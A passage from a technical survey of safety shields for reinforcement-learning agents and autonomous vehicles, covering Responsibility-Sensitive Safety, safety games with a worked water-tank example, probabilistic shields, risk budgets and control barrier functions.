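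Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* how to use these rules as a shield. Each rule pairs a condition on present positions and speeds with a response that is safe if the condition holds when the response begins. As in the Simplex architecture, the learned controller drives until the condition is about to fail, and a fallback controller carries out the response. But each rule covers only one of a great many kinds of traffic situation, and where no rule applies, the learned controller drives without this protection.

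Hasuo also observed that people had proved most of these rules by hand, which leaves room for mistakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rules for following another car prevent collisions. A computer-checked proof removes doubts about the algebra, but the equations may still not describe real roads.

### Variable roads and brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed Mobileye's formula for safe following distance in common situations but found that it can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. The criticism came from inside the project, since Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and supported the research. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4, and both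 brake at once. The rear car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the front car 50, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres before the two speeds match, so cars that start 10 metres apart collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The original proof avoids this case by assuming that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. Koopman and colleagues add a term to cover it.

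Their larger objection is that nobody knows the braking values precisely. Braking depends on the tyres, the brake temperature, the slope and curve of the road, and the surface under each wheel. In a tight bend, turning uses part of the tyres' grip and leaves less for braking. Conditions can also change during the manoeuvre, as when a car braking on dry tarmac reaches ice halfway down a hill. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each can brake. A car that always allowed for the worst case would stay more than half a kilometre behind the next one even on a dry day, which other road users would not tolerate. Using probabilities in the equations would make the distances more reasonable, but it would lose much of the benefit of having a proof.

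Measurement errors have a similar effect. In the example with both cars at 20 metres per second, suppose the rear car's sensor reads 20 when its true speed is 21. The safe distance is then 46.3 metres, but the shield maintains only 40.4. This is a labelling error, because the shield applies the rule correctly but uses the wrong speed. Hasuo describes work on rules that allow for errors in perception, but a larger allowance again means a larger gap.

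Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, writing that the parameters could differ between wet, icy and snowy roads. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) presented RSS as a way to start a discussion with carmakers and regulators. IEEE has since published its *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, which helps developers choose values according to the traffic scenario and the road. It supplements a 2022 standard on the behaviour a car should expect from other road users, which IEEE extended in 2025 to more lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. These documents help more with B, the front car's braking, than with b, which depends on the state of the car's own brakes and tyres.

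Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car operates into many small domains, such as dry, flat motorway or a steep hill with ice. Each domain has its own limits on the parameters and its own proof. The car must then identify which domain it is in. It can use weather reports and maps to do this, for example by switching to the ice domain before it reaches a bridge on a freezing night. This seems to me the most convincing reply, though it replaces uncertainty about physics with uncertainty about which domain applies. If the car selects the dry domain on an icy bridge, its proof does not cover the actual conditions. But engineers can test each domain on a track and improve the selection separately.

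### Legal and ethical norms

RSS expresses a legal idea in numbers. Other researchers start from norms and formalise them in deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) recasts RSS this way, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. The original equations determine when a car must brake, but they don't let anyone derive the logical consequences of the rules, such as whether one duty implies another.

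Exceptions are one reason to use such a logic. "Keep to the right" gives way to "let ambulances pass", which in turn may give way to a police officer's signal. In temporal logic, designers have to write every exception into the formula for the rule it affects, whereas in defeasible logic they can add it as a separate rule with higher priority. The normative supervisor that Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced in 2021 uses a defeasible logic. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes how the supervisor translates the agent's current state and the norms that apply into a logical theory, from which a theorem prover works out what follows. A shield can use these conclusions to decide which actions to permit. Neufeld uses them during training to decide when to punish the agent, and finds that the method works whatever the size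 of the punishment. An agent trained with penalties still needs a check at run time.

Norms also cover what to do after a violation. A driver must not block a junction, and a driver who does block it must clear it quickly. The formula G ¬block cannot express the second duty, because once the car blocks the junction, the formula is permanently violated and its automaton has no further moves. Designers can add a second formula, or they can assign a penalty to each violation and have the agent choose the option with the lowest penalty. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) applies penalties to well-known puzzles about duties, using rules that a solver may break, with a penalty, when it cannot satisfy them all. Penalties keep the agent acting sensibly after a violation, but someone has to choose them, and a shield that trades one violation against another no longer guarantees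 either rule.

The same choice arises when rules conflict. A mechanism that halts a program can easily combine safety rules, because halting breaks none of them, but a car may be unable to obey all its rules at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules for following traffic so that each nearby vehicle sets only an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car can obey them all by keeping to the lowest limit. A rule that the car must also speed up when another approaches fast from behind could have required it to accelerate and brake at once. Their basic definitions do conflict at junctions, where routes of different shapes overlap, because the car's duty to one vehicle may require it to follow a different route from the one its duty to another vehicle requires. They deal with this by changing the definitions and giving some routes priority.

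Designers who use deontic logic still have to make such decisions. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) extends the logic of "seeing to it" to agents in uncertain environments, but leaves conflicts between norms to future work. Designers also cannot find every conflict by reading the rules, because two rules that are compatible on a dry road may leave a car with no permitted action on ice.

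## Computing which actions are safe in a known environment

Software can find such dead ends before deployment. Given a specification and a model of what the environment may do, it computes the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the actions that keep it safe in each of them. The algorithm treats this as a game against the environment and assumes that the environment always makes the worst move for the agent. While the agent runs, the shield only needs to look up the current state and block any action not on the safe list for that state.

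### The safety game

A state of the game combines a state of the environment with a state of the specification's automaton. In the tank example, it records the water level and how long the valve has held its current setting. In each round, starting from state s, the agent picks an action a, the environment picks a response e that the model allows, and δ(s, a, e) gives the next state. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a state that violates the specification. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing no matter how the environment responds.

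An algorithm finds this region by elimination:

1. Start with W₀, the set of all states that satisfy the specification.
2. Remove every state in which each available action has at least one response that leads out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 on the remaining states until a pass removes nothing.

As a formula, each pass computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : some action a has δ(s, a, e) ∈ Wᵢ for every response e }

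The final set W is a fixed point, so another pass leaves it unchanged. The shield allows action a in state s exactly when δ(s, a, e) is in W for every response e.

The algorithm must stop because there are finitely many states and every pass except the last removes at least one. The last pass removes none, so every state in W has at least one allowed action, and the shield always leaves the agent a move. Every allowed action leads to a state in W, whatever the environment does. A run that starts in W therefore stays in W, where every state satisfies the specification.

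The algorithm also removes only the states it has to. From a state removed in the first pass, the environment can cause a violation in one step. From a state removed later, it can force the game into a state removed earlier, and eventually into a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For any action the shield blocks, there is an environment consistent with the model in which taking that action would leave some chance of a violation, however the agent behaved afterwards. The shield doesn't change the actions of a policy that is already safe against everything the model allows.

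Repeated passes over a large set are slow, so practical versions work backwards from the violations. They keep a count of the safe actions left in each state. When they remove a state, they follow its incoming transitions backwards, cross out the actions that can lead to it, and remove any state with no safe action left. They process each transition once, so the running time is proportional to the number of states and transitions.

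Computing which actions are safe is difficult when an environment has many states. The single tank modelled below has 606 states. Two such tanks on a shared supply have 367,236, three have about 223 million, and four have about 135 billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Designers can shrink a model by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination or the air temperature.

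The model must specify which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a shield against bad states remains valid if its model contains every transition that can occur, even if it also contains some that cannot. Extra transitions make the shield more restrictive than necessary, but a single missing one can invalidate the guarantee.

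### The water tank

Take the hot-water tank again, but allow levels of exactly 0 and 100 litres. The level changes by 0 to +2 litres a second while the valve is open and by −1 to 0 while it is closed, and each new setting still has to last three seconds. In whole litres there are 101 levels. The valve has six phases, because it is either open or closed, and it must either hold that setting for two more seconds, hold it for one more, or is free to change. That gives 606 states, and the algorithm needs two passes to find the unsafe ones:

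| Valve phase | Levels removed in pass 1 | Levels removed in pass 2 | Safe levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, two more seconds to hold | 99, 100 | 97, 98 | 0 to 96 |
| Open, one more second to hold | 99, 100 | none | 0 to 98 |
| Open, free to close | none | none | 0 to 100 |
| Closed, two more seconds to hold | 0 | 1 | 2 to 100 |
| Closed, one more second to hold | 0 | none | 1 to 100 |
| Closed, free to open | none | none | 0 to 100 |

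A third pass removes nothing, so 597 states are safe. One second after the valve opens, it must stay open for two more seconds, and the level may have risen by 2 litres. In the table, that phase is safe up to 96 litres, so the shield lets the agent open the valve only at 94 litres or below. By the same reasoning, the agent may keep the valve open at 98 or below, close it at 3 or above, and keep it closed at 1 or above.

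Suppose the level is 96, the valve is closed and free to open, and the agent asks to open it. The shield keeps the valve closed until the level has fallen to 94. If the agent then opens the valve and the inflow runs at its maximum, the level reaches exactly 100 at the end of the third second, when the shield closes the valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has slightly different limits, 93 litres for opening the valve and 4 for closing it, because their specification forbids levels of exactly 0 and 100. Their game has 602 states. Of these, 600 pair one of six valve phases with one of a hundred one-litre bands, and the other two represent failure and behaviour outside the model. All these limits depend on the flow rates in the model. If the pump delivered 3 litres a second, a limit of 94 would be too high.

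The same computation detects specifications that no agent can satisfy. If each setting had to last 51 seconds, opening the valve could add 102 litres, which would be unsafe at any starting level. A closed valve would have to stay closed until the tank ran dry, and an open valve could neither close safely nor stay open forever, so the algorithm would remove every state. At 50 seconds a shield still exists, but it can open the valve only when the tank is empty. When no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to lower the safety requirements if they can.

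### Offering safe actions or correcting the agent's choice

A pre-shield lists safe actions for the agent, and a post-shield overwrites the agent's unsafe choices. Both use the same winning region and give the same guarantee.

Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the agent. It is easy to add when the learning algorithm accepts a mask, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden, but can be hard to add otherwise. Several standard algorithms have versions that accept a mask. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes the shield once, before training, and then supplies the mask at every step through a wrapper around the environment.

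A post-shield requires no change to the agent and works even on a policy that has finished training, but its designers must decide what replaces a blocked action. In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic construction, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance for each situation. They also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The shield substitutes an action of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe.

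Some agents choose continuous quantities, such as motor forces, so their safe actions cannot all be listed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares ways of handling this on benchmark tasks. It found no efficient general method for masking continuous actions unless the safe ones form roughly a box, with a separate range for each quantity. It recommends replacing an unsafe action with a failsafe one, and advises against projection, which moves the action to a nearby safe one. Projection was more complex to implement. It also intervened more often, plausibly because a minimal correction leaves the agent at the edge of the safe region, where its next choice is likely to be unsafe too.

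A shield and its environment together form a larger Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that converges on such processes also converges with a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof requires the shield to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, and in general the agent must also observe the shield's state. Otherwise the shield can seem inconsistent. For example, if a tank's controller observes only the water level, its request to close the valve at 50 litres sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, depending on how long the valve has been open.

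### Shields that limit how long they deviate

One correction can make others necessary. In the traffic-light example of Bloem and colleagues, suppose the farm road has green and a faulty controller then gives green to both roads. The shield can change this to red for both, or leave green on the farm road alone. Either could be what the controller should have produced, so the shield tracks both possibilities. Red for both is the better correction, because either road can then be given green in the next step. If the shield left the farm road on green and the controller then gave green to the highway, the shield would have to intervene again.

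Bloem and colleagues make this a requirement. A k-stabilising shield may deviate from the design's output for at most k steps in a row, counting from the step in which the design makes a violation unavoidable. If the design errs again during this period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer has to stay close to the design's output. Their software first looks for a shield with k = 1 and increases k until it finds one.

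For some specifications, no k is large enough. Suppose a machine must run forever in either mode A or mode B, and its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick a mode, say A. If the machine then runs in mode B, the shield must override it at every step, although the machine made only one error.

Tracking what a design may have been meant to do also takes computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of states in the specification's automaton. Bloem and colleagues tested their software on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data connection. A set of rules with 12 automaton states took 0.1 seconds, one with 15 took 65 seconds, and one with 17 exceeded the one-hour limit. They argue that this growth should rarely cause trouble, because a system's critical rules are usually few and simple.

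A short deviation by the shield can still have a lasting effect. In another test, a faulty arbiter tried to start a data transfer too early, and the shield blocked it for that one step. The arbiter carried on as though the transfer had begun and did not try to start another until the blocked one would have ended, so the system lost a whole transfer.

The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues built for learning agents have no such limit. The agent observes the new state after each correction and chooses again, so the shield doesn't need to infer what the agent was trying to do. But if the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions, the shield has to keep overriding it.

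### Experiments with shielded learning

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents that learned with and without a shield on five small simulated tasks. They plotted the reward per episode over 100 episodes for the grid tasks, about 150 for the car and maze tasks, and 1,000 for the tank task.

| Task | Learning method | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit regions of a 9 × 9 grid in order | Q-learning | under 2 seconds | no negative rewards, faster learning |
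| The same on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle | Q-learning | under 2 seconds | best route found in one of four settings |
| Drive a car around a block | deep Q-network | 2 seconds | no crashes, faster learning |
| Run the water tank cheaply | Q-learning and SARSA | under 1 second | optimal policy reached much sooner |
| Clear an 18 × 5 maze while avoiding a ghost | approximate Q-learning | under 7 seconds | maze cleared from the first episode |

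Q-learning and SARSA estimate the long-term reward of each action in each state. A deep Q-network makes this estimate with a neural network.

Heavier penalties did not make up for the lack of a shield. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions still had episodes with negative rewards. Alshiekh and colleagues add in the longer version of the article that it never reached the maximum reward. Shielded agents learned faster partly because they could learn about several actions at once. When an agent submits a ranking of three actions and all are unsafe, it can update its estimates for those three and for the shield's replacement in a single step, without crashing.

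A shield may need little information. The car's shield could work from the on-off signals of eight sensors alone, without the car's exact position. The sensors register any wall less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees per step, so if it is heading straight for a wall, it has about 20 steps to turn, enough for 150 degrees.

These tasks were favourable to shielding. On the grids, the designers computed the shield from an exact model of the environment, so the shielded agents began with knowledge that the others had to acquire by crashing. The article does not mention repeated runs, although results in reinforcement learning can vary widely with the random seed. The longer version includes the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced the rules without changing the agent's performance, but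 it took its inputs from the simulator's internal state, while the agent had only images of the screen. The shield therefore avoided the labelling errors that one using a camera would face.

Könighofer and colleagues tested a drone with and without a shield, alongside a second drone that might try to collide with it. Over five runs, the shielded drone learned the task, on average, in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed.

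### Penalties, late shields and reliance on the shield

When a post-shield replaces an action, the designers have to decide what reward to assign to the agent's original choice. They can penalize it, so that the agent learns to avoid that action without ever carrying it out. Or they can assign it the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because choosing one has the same effect as choosing its safe replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, since even penalties do not guarantee that the final policy never chooses an unsafe action.

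The evidence on penalizing agents for corrected actions is mixed. On the larger grid, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty found the best route. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, however, training with a penalty gave the best results. Both findings may be right, because penalties make an agent keep away from the boundary of the safe region. This hurts performance if the best route runs along the boundary, but helps if frequent corrections disrupt learning.

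Studies also disagree about which action the training data should record. Könighofer and colleagues recommend linking the reward to the action the shield carried out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found that recording the safe action helped learning with projection but harmed it with replacement. It suggests that a replacement often differs so much from the agent's choice that the agent's policy would be unlikely to produce it. Designers who use replacement should therefore test both ways of recording.

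Adding a post-shield to a finished policy gives the full guarantee immediately, provided the system is in the winning region when the shield is switched on. If operators switch it on one second after the valve has opened at 98 litres, the tank may overflow before the valve is allowed to close. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for states outside the region, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available. Adding a shield after training may also make the policy perform worse, because the shield's corrections can lead to states that the policy rarely met in training. If a controller learned to keep the tank near 97 litres, the shield will repeatedly block it from opening the valve, which its training did not prepare it for.

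Removing a shield is more dangerous. Suppose an agent has learned to request an open valve at every step because the shield always closed it in time. Without the shield, a tank that starts at 50 litres and fills at the maximum inflow rate overflows in the 26th second.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents trained with a safety filter come to depend on it. They trained 880 agents using two learning algorithms, several kinds of filter, different penalty schemes and ten random seeds. They then tested each final policy 100 times, both with and without the filter. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. The filters that helped learning most used a safe region defined in advance and switched to a backup controller when the agent was about to leave it.

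Carr and colleagues propose withdrawing the shield gradually, so that the agent learns to imitate it. They suggest this for shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not dangerous. Removing the shield also makes the agent easier to verify, because the analysis no longer has to include it. In their experiments, the agents stayed safe after the shield was gone, but this result covers only the runs they tested and does not replace the shield's guarantee. Where a violation could injure someone, the shield should stay on unless a separate proof shows that the policy is safe without it.

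### Measuring interventions and lost reward

The simplest measure of a post-shield's activity is its intervention rate, the share of steps in which it changes the agent's action. A falling rate during training suggests that the agent is learning to act safely without help, but a low rate can also mean that the shield's model omits a hazard. A pre-shield's rate is always zero because it masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Designers can instead record how often the agent would have chosen a forbidden action without the mask.

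Safety and performance need to be measured separately. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) reports the average reward per episode after training, the average number of violations per episode after training, and the total number of violations during training. An agent that is perfectly safe after training may have crashed hundreds of times during it.

Lost reward is the difference between what an agent earns without a shield and what it earns with one. The shield may block high-reward actions, as when Könighofer and colleagues' strictest shield made a drone fly around a building instead of through a narrow gap. It may also hinder learning, because exploring unsafe states can help an agent learn its task. Longer training may fix the second problem, but designers can reduce the first only by changing the specification or making the model more precise.

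Designers can find out which cause applies, and whether the agent depends on the shield, by training agents with and without a shield and testing each both ways. The comparison has to be fair. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning, they found that some had given the unshielded agents harder starting positions, made them learn to recover from crashes that no real vehicle would survive, or tuned the settings only for the safe method. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected these problems. This weakens the claim that shields speed up learning, but not the safety guarantee, which rests on a proof.

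### Proving the shield's code correct

The proof above covers the algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain mistakes. Bloem and colleagues point out that designers can certify either the software that generates shields or each shield it produces. Their tool can pass a finished shield to a model checker, a program that searches all reachable states for violations. Shields can be small enough for this to be practical. The traffic-light shield reduces to five memory cells and 41 logic gates, or to three gates and no memory without the rule about passing through red.

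Checking a winning region is also much simpler than finding one. A separate program can take the proposed region and list of allowed actions and confirm four things:

- the starting state is in the region;
- every state in the region satisfies the specification;
- every state in the region has at least one allowed action;
- every response to an allowed action leads back into the region.

For the tank, the last test covers 787 combinations of state and allowed action, with 1,964 possible responses in total. If the region passes, it is safe even if the software that computed it has errors. Engineers then have to trust only the short checking program, the compiler, the hardware and the code that connects the shield to the valve.

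A proof assistant can reduce how much must still be taken on trust. Lean, for example, is a language for writing definitions and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. Writing such proofs used to take experts a great deal of work, and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) shows how much AI has reduced it. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry, into Lean. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The agents finished in 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step.

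The safety-game proof is tiny in comparison. Proving a real program correct takes more work, because the proof must also cover the program's data structures and the exact behaviour of its programming language. Even so, the cost of expert labour is no longer a convincing reason to leave a safety-critical shield unproved.

A machine-checked proof would not show that the model matches the real system, as with the rules for following another car. The work on finite groups exposed typographical errors, dropped hypotheses and 34 more notable departures from the published record, because the kernel rejects flawed steps. It does not check the flow rate, which the proof takes as an assumption. If a leak raises the maximum outflow from 1 litre a second to 2, a valve that closes at 3 litres can leave the tank dry before it is allowed to open again. The proof would still be correct, so engineers have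 to find the leak by measuring the tank.

Lean also cannot confirm that 100 litres is a safe amount for the floor beneath the tank. Someone still has to compare the specification with what the system's users need, however easy proofs become to produce.

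## Shielding under uncertainty and in continuous motion

The safety game treats every response the model allows as a threat, however unlikely. That suits a tank whose flow rates have firm limits, but not a delivery drone, because a strong enough gust could carry it into a building from almost any cell near its route. If every option carries some risk, the algorithm removes every state and no shield exists. If one risk-free option remains, the shield may allow little else. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained only for reward had a 12.5 per cent chance of falling into the pit. A worst-case shield prevented every fall, but it blocked 98 per cent of the agent's choices.

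Designers can instead accept violations that are sufficiently improbable. They then need the probability of each transition, whereas a worst-case shield needs only a list of the possible transitions. A crash under a worst-case shield proves that the model, the labels or the software was wrong, but a shield that accepts a 1 per cent risk will allow some crashes even when all three are right.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

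Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compute the lowest achievable risk of each action. This is the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes that action now and the safest available action at every later step. The calculation works backwards. With no steps left, the risk r₀(s) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. With k steps left, it is

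rₖ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · rₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk rₖ(s) of a safe state is the risk of its safest action, and an unsafe state always has risk 1.

The shield then allows action a in state s if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ r(s)

where designers choose δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The article's introduction can be read as if δ limited the difference between two risks, but the definition limits their ratio. With δ = ½, an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one:

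| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% or more | any |

The rule therefore allows the most extra risk, in absolute terms, where the agent is already in most danger. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because in some situations every action is risky, and a fixed limit of, say, 5 per cent could leave the agent with no action. A drawback, shown in the first row of the table, is that the rule forbids every action with any risk whenever a risk-free action exists, just as a worst-case shield would.

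They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase, and on a simulated warehouse with forklifts. To estimate the probabilities, they counted how often each ghost made each move in small mazes, given roughly where the player was. The shield's model leaves out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger. This reduces one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², which is still too many to analyse at once. They therefore analysed each position separately, looked only ten steps ahead, and treated the ghosts as independent. The largest maze still took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

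Catching the player cost 500 points and clearing the maze earned 500. The results are averages over 300 training episodes:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

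In the warehouse, the share of successful episodes rose from 16 per cent without a shield to 31, 59 and 71 per cent when the shield covered the two, four and eight crossings nearest the exit. Covering more crossings made little further difference.

The shield helped, but the agent still lost 93 per cent of its games against three ghosts, so it was not safe in any ordinary sense. Jansen and colleagues attribute these losses to the ten-step horizon. Several ghosts can slowly encircle the player, and by the time the danger is within ten steps there may be no escape. A longer horizon would take more computation and rely more on the learned ghost model, whose errors accumulate with every step.

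### How small risks add up

The rule has a second weakness, which a longer horizon would not remove. Each action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but at the next step the shield again allows the agent to take a risk.

In an example adapted from Heck and colleagues, a robot must cross three ledges. The third carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk of a fall. At each of the first two, the robot can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10 per cent risk. The safest policy has a total risk of 10 per cent. Taking the first shortcut and then behaving safely has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. This is less than twice the minimum, so a shield with δ = ½ allows it. The same calculation applies at the second ledge, so the shield allows that shortcut too. A robot that takes both shortcuts has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or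 27.1 per cent, which is more than twice the minimum.

Over long runs the effect is much larger. If each step carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, this gives:

| Steps | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. To keep the total risk over those steps below 1 per cent, designers would have to hold the risk of each step to about one in 100,000. Even if the risks are not independent, the total can't exceed the sum of the risks of the individual steps. A limit on risk therefore means little unless it states the period it covers.

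Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They mention a stricter rule that would assume the worst later choices instead of the safest ones and allow only actions whose risk stays below a fixed limit. This rule bounds the total risk, but it may be too restrictive or leave the agent without any permitted action.

### Keeping the total risk below a limit

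A natural remedy is a risk budget. Suppose the robot's total risk must not exceed 20 per cent. The safest policy already carries a 10 per cent risk, which leaves a budget of 10 percentage points. The first shortcut adds 9 points, raising the total to 19 per cent. The second would add 8.1 points rather than 9, because the robot reaches it only 90 per cent of the time. This would exceed the budget, so the shield blocks the second shortcut and the total stays at 19 per cent.

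The budget works here because the robot has only one route to follow. Suppose instead that the robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability, and that each corridor offers a safe action and one that is certain to cause a crash. The risk limit is 50 per cent, so a robot that takes the dangerous action in only one of the corridors stays within it. In either corridor, the shield calculates that the dangerous action uses 50 points and allows it. A robot that takes the dangerous action in both corridors therefore crashes every time, although the shield never records more than 50 points of risk in a run.

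Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that already respects it. If the shield blocks the dangerous action on the left, it interferes with a robot that would have been careful on the right. If it allows that action, it has to block the dangerous action on the right, which interferes with a robot that would have been careful on the left. Total risk depends on what the agent would do in every possible run, but the shield observes only one. Claims about who could have prevented a harm are hard to check at run time for the same reason. Worst-case shields avoid this problem because their risk limit is zero, so there is no risk to divide between runs.

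Designers who want a firm limit therefore have to decide where the agent may take risks. Heck and colleagues propose basing this decision on the agent's own behaviour. The shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the agent's proposed choices one by one and adds each to the permitted set only if the worst policy the enlarged set allows still respects the limit. Once it has accepted the dangerous action on the left, it will always refuse the one on the right. The shield must wait until an episode ends to add choices. Otherwise, it would accept the left action in runs that go left and the right action in runs that go right, and the total risk would again be 100 per cent.

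They tested this on four simulated models. For a delivery drone on the smaller of two grids, with a limit of 20 per cent and an agent trained only for reward, the results were:

| Shield | Crash probability | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Worst-case | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the difference from the safest action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built up between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
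| Built from earlier logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues behaved like the worst-case shield throughout, because every model had a risk-free option. The shield that limits the difference broke the limit here but did better on the larger grid, where it kept the crash probability to 13.9 per cent and allowed 91.5 per cent of choices, compared with 73.3 per cent for the shield built up between episodes. The difference rule can perform well, but designers can't rely on it. The new shields handled at least 700 queries a second and used less than 500 megabytes of memory. Their guarantee assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right.

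### Limiting speed near an obstacle

Robots and vehicles change position and speed continuously, so a table of states and actions doesn't fit them well. A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive or zero in the safe region and negative outside it, and thus measures the remaining margin. The shield allows an action only if the margin shrinks slowly enough:

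dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The margin can shrink quickly far from danger but cannot shrink at the boundary, so a system that starts in the safe region stays there.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall in metres, and let α(h) = 0.5h. The distance shrinks at the robot's approach speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5h. At 4 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second, so if the learned agent outputs a speed of 5, the shield reduces it to 2. The limit falls as the robot gets closer. If the robot starts at 4 metres and always drives at the limit, it is still 2.7 centimetres from the wall after ten seconds.

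When the robot can move in several directions, the shield looks for the smallest correction. It solves

minimise ‖a − a_requested‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the agent requests 5 metres per second towards the wall and 3 along it, the shield reduces the speed towards the wall to 2. It leaves the speed along the wall at 3 because that motion does not affect the distance to the wall. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding this correction is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

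The hard part is finding a valid h. The formula v ≤ 0.5h assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. At 30 metres it permits 15 metres per second, but a vehicle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop from that speed. Its h must account for the stopping distance, for example h = distance − v²/6. The work of constructing a suitable function can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

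Designers can allow for disturbances if they can bound them. If the obstacle is another vehicle that may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5h − 0.5, and the limit at 4 metres falls to 1.5 metres per second. Below 1 metre the limit is negative, so the robot must back away. If a wall blocks its retreat, no permitted action exists. Moving obstacles therefore make barrier functions much harder to construct. Measurement errors need a similar allowance. If the sensor reads 20 centimetres too far, the simple rule still permits 0.1 metres per second at the moment of contact.

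### Keeping an escape plan

A predictive shield plans at each step instead of requiring a single formula that covers every state. It looks for a plan that starts with the agent's action, or one close to it, and ends within a fixed number of steps in a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For many vehicles, this region is the set of states in which they are stationary. If the shield finds such a plan, it carries out the first action and saves the rest. Otherwise, it follows the plan saved at the previous step. The robot arm described at the beginning works this way, with a braking manoeuvre as its plan.

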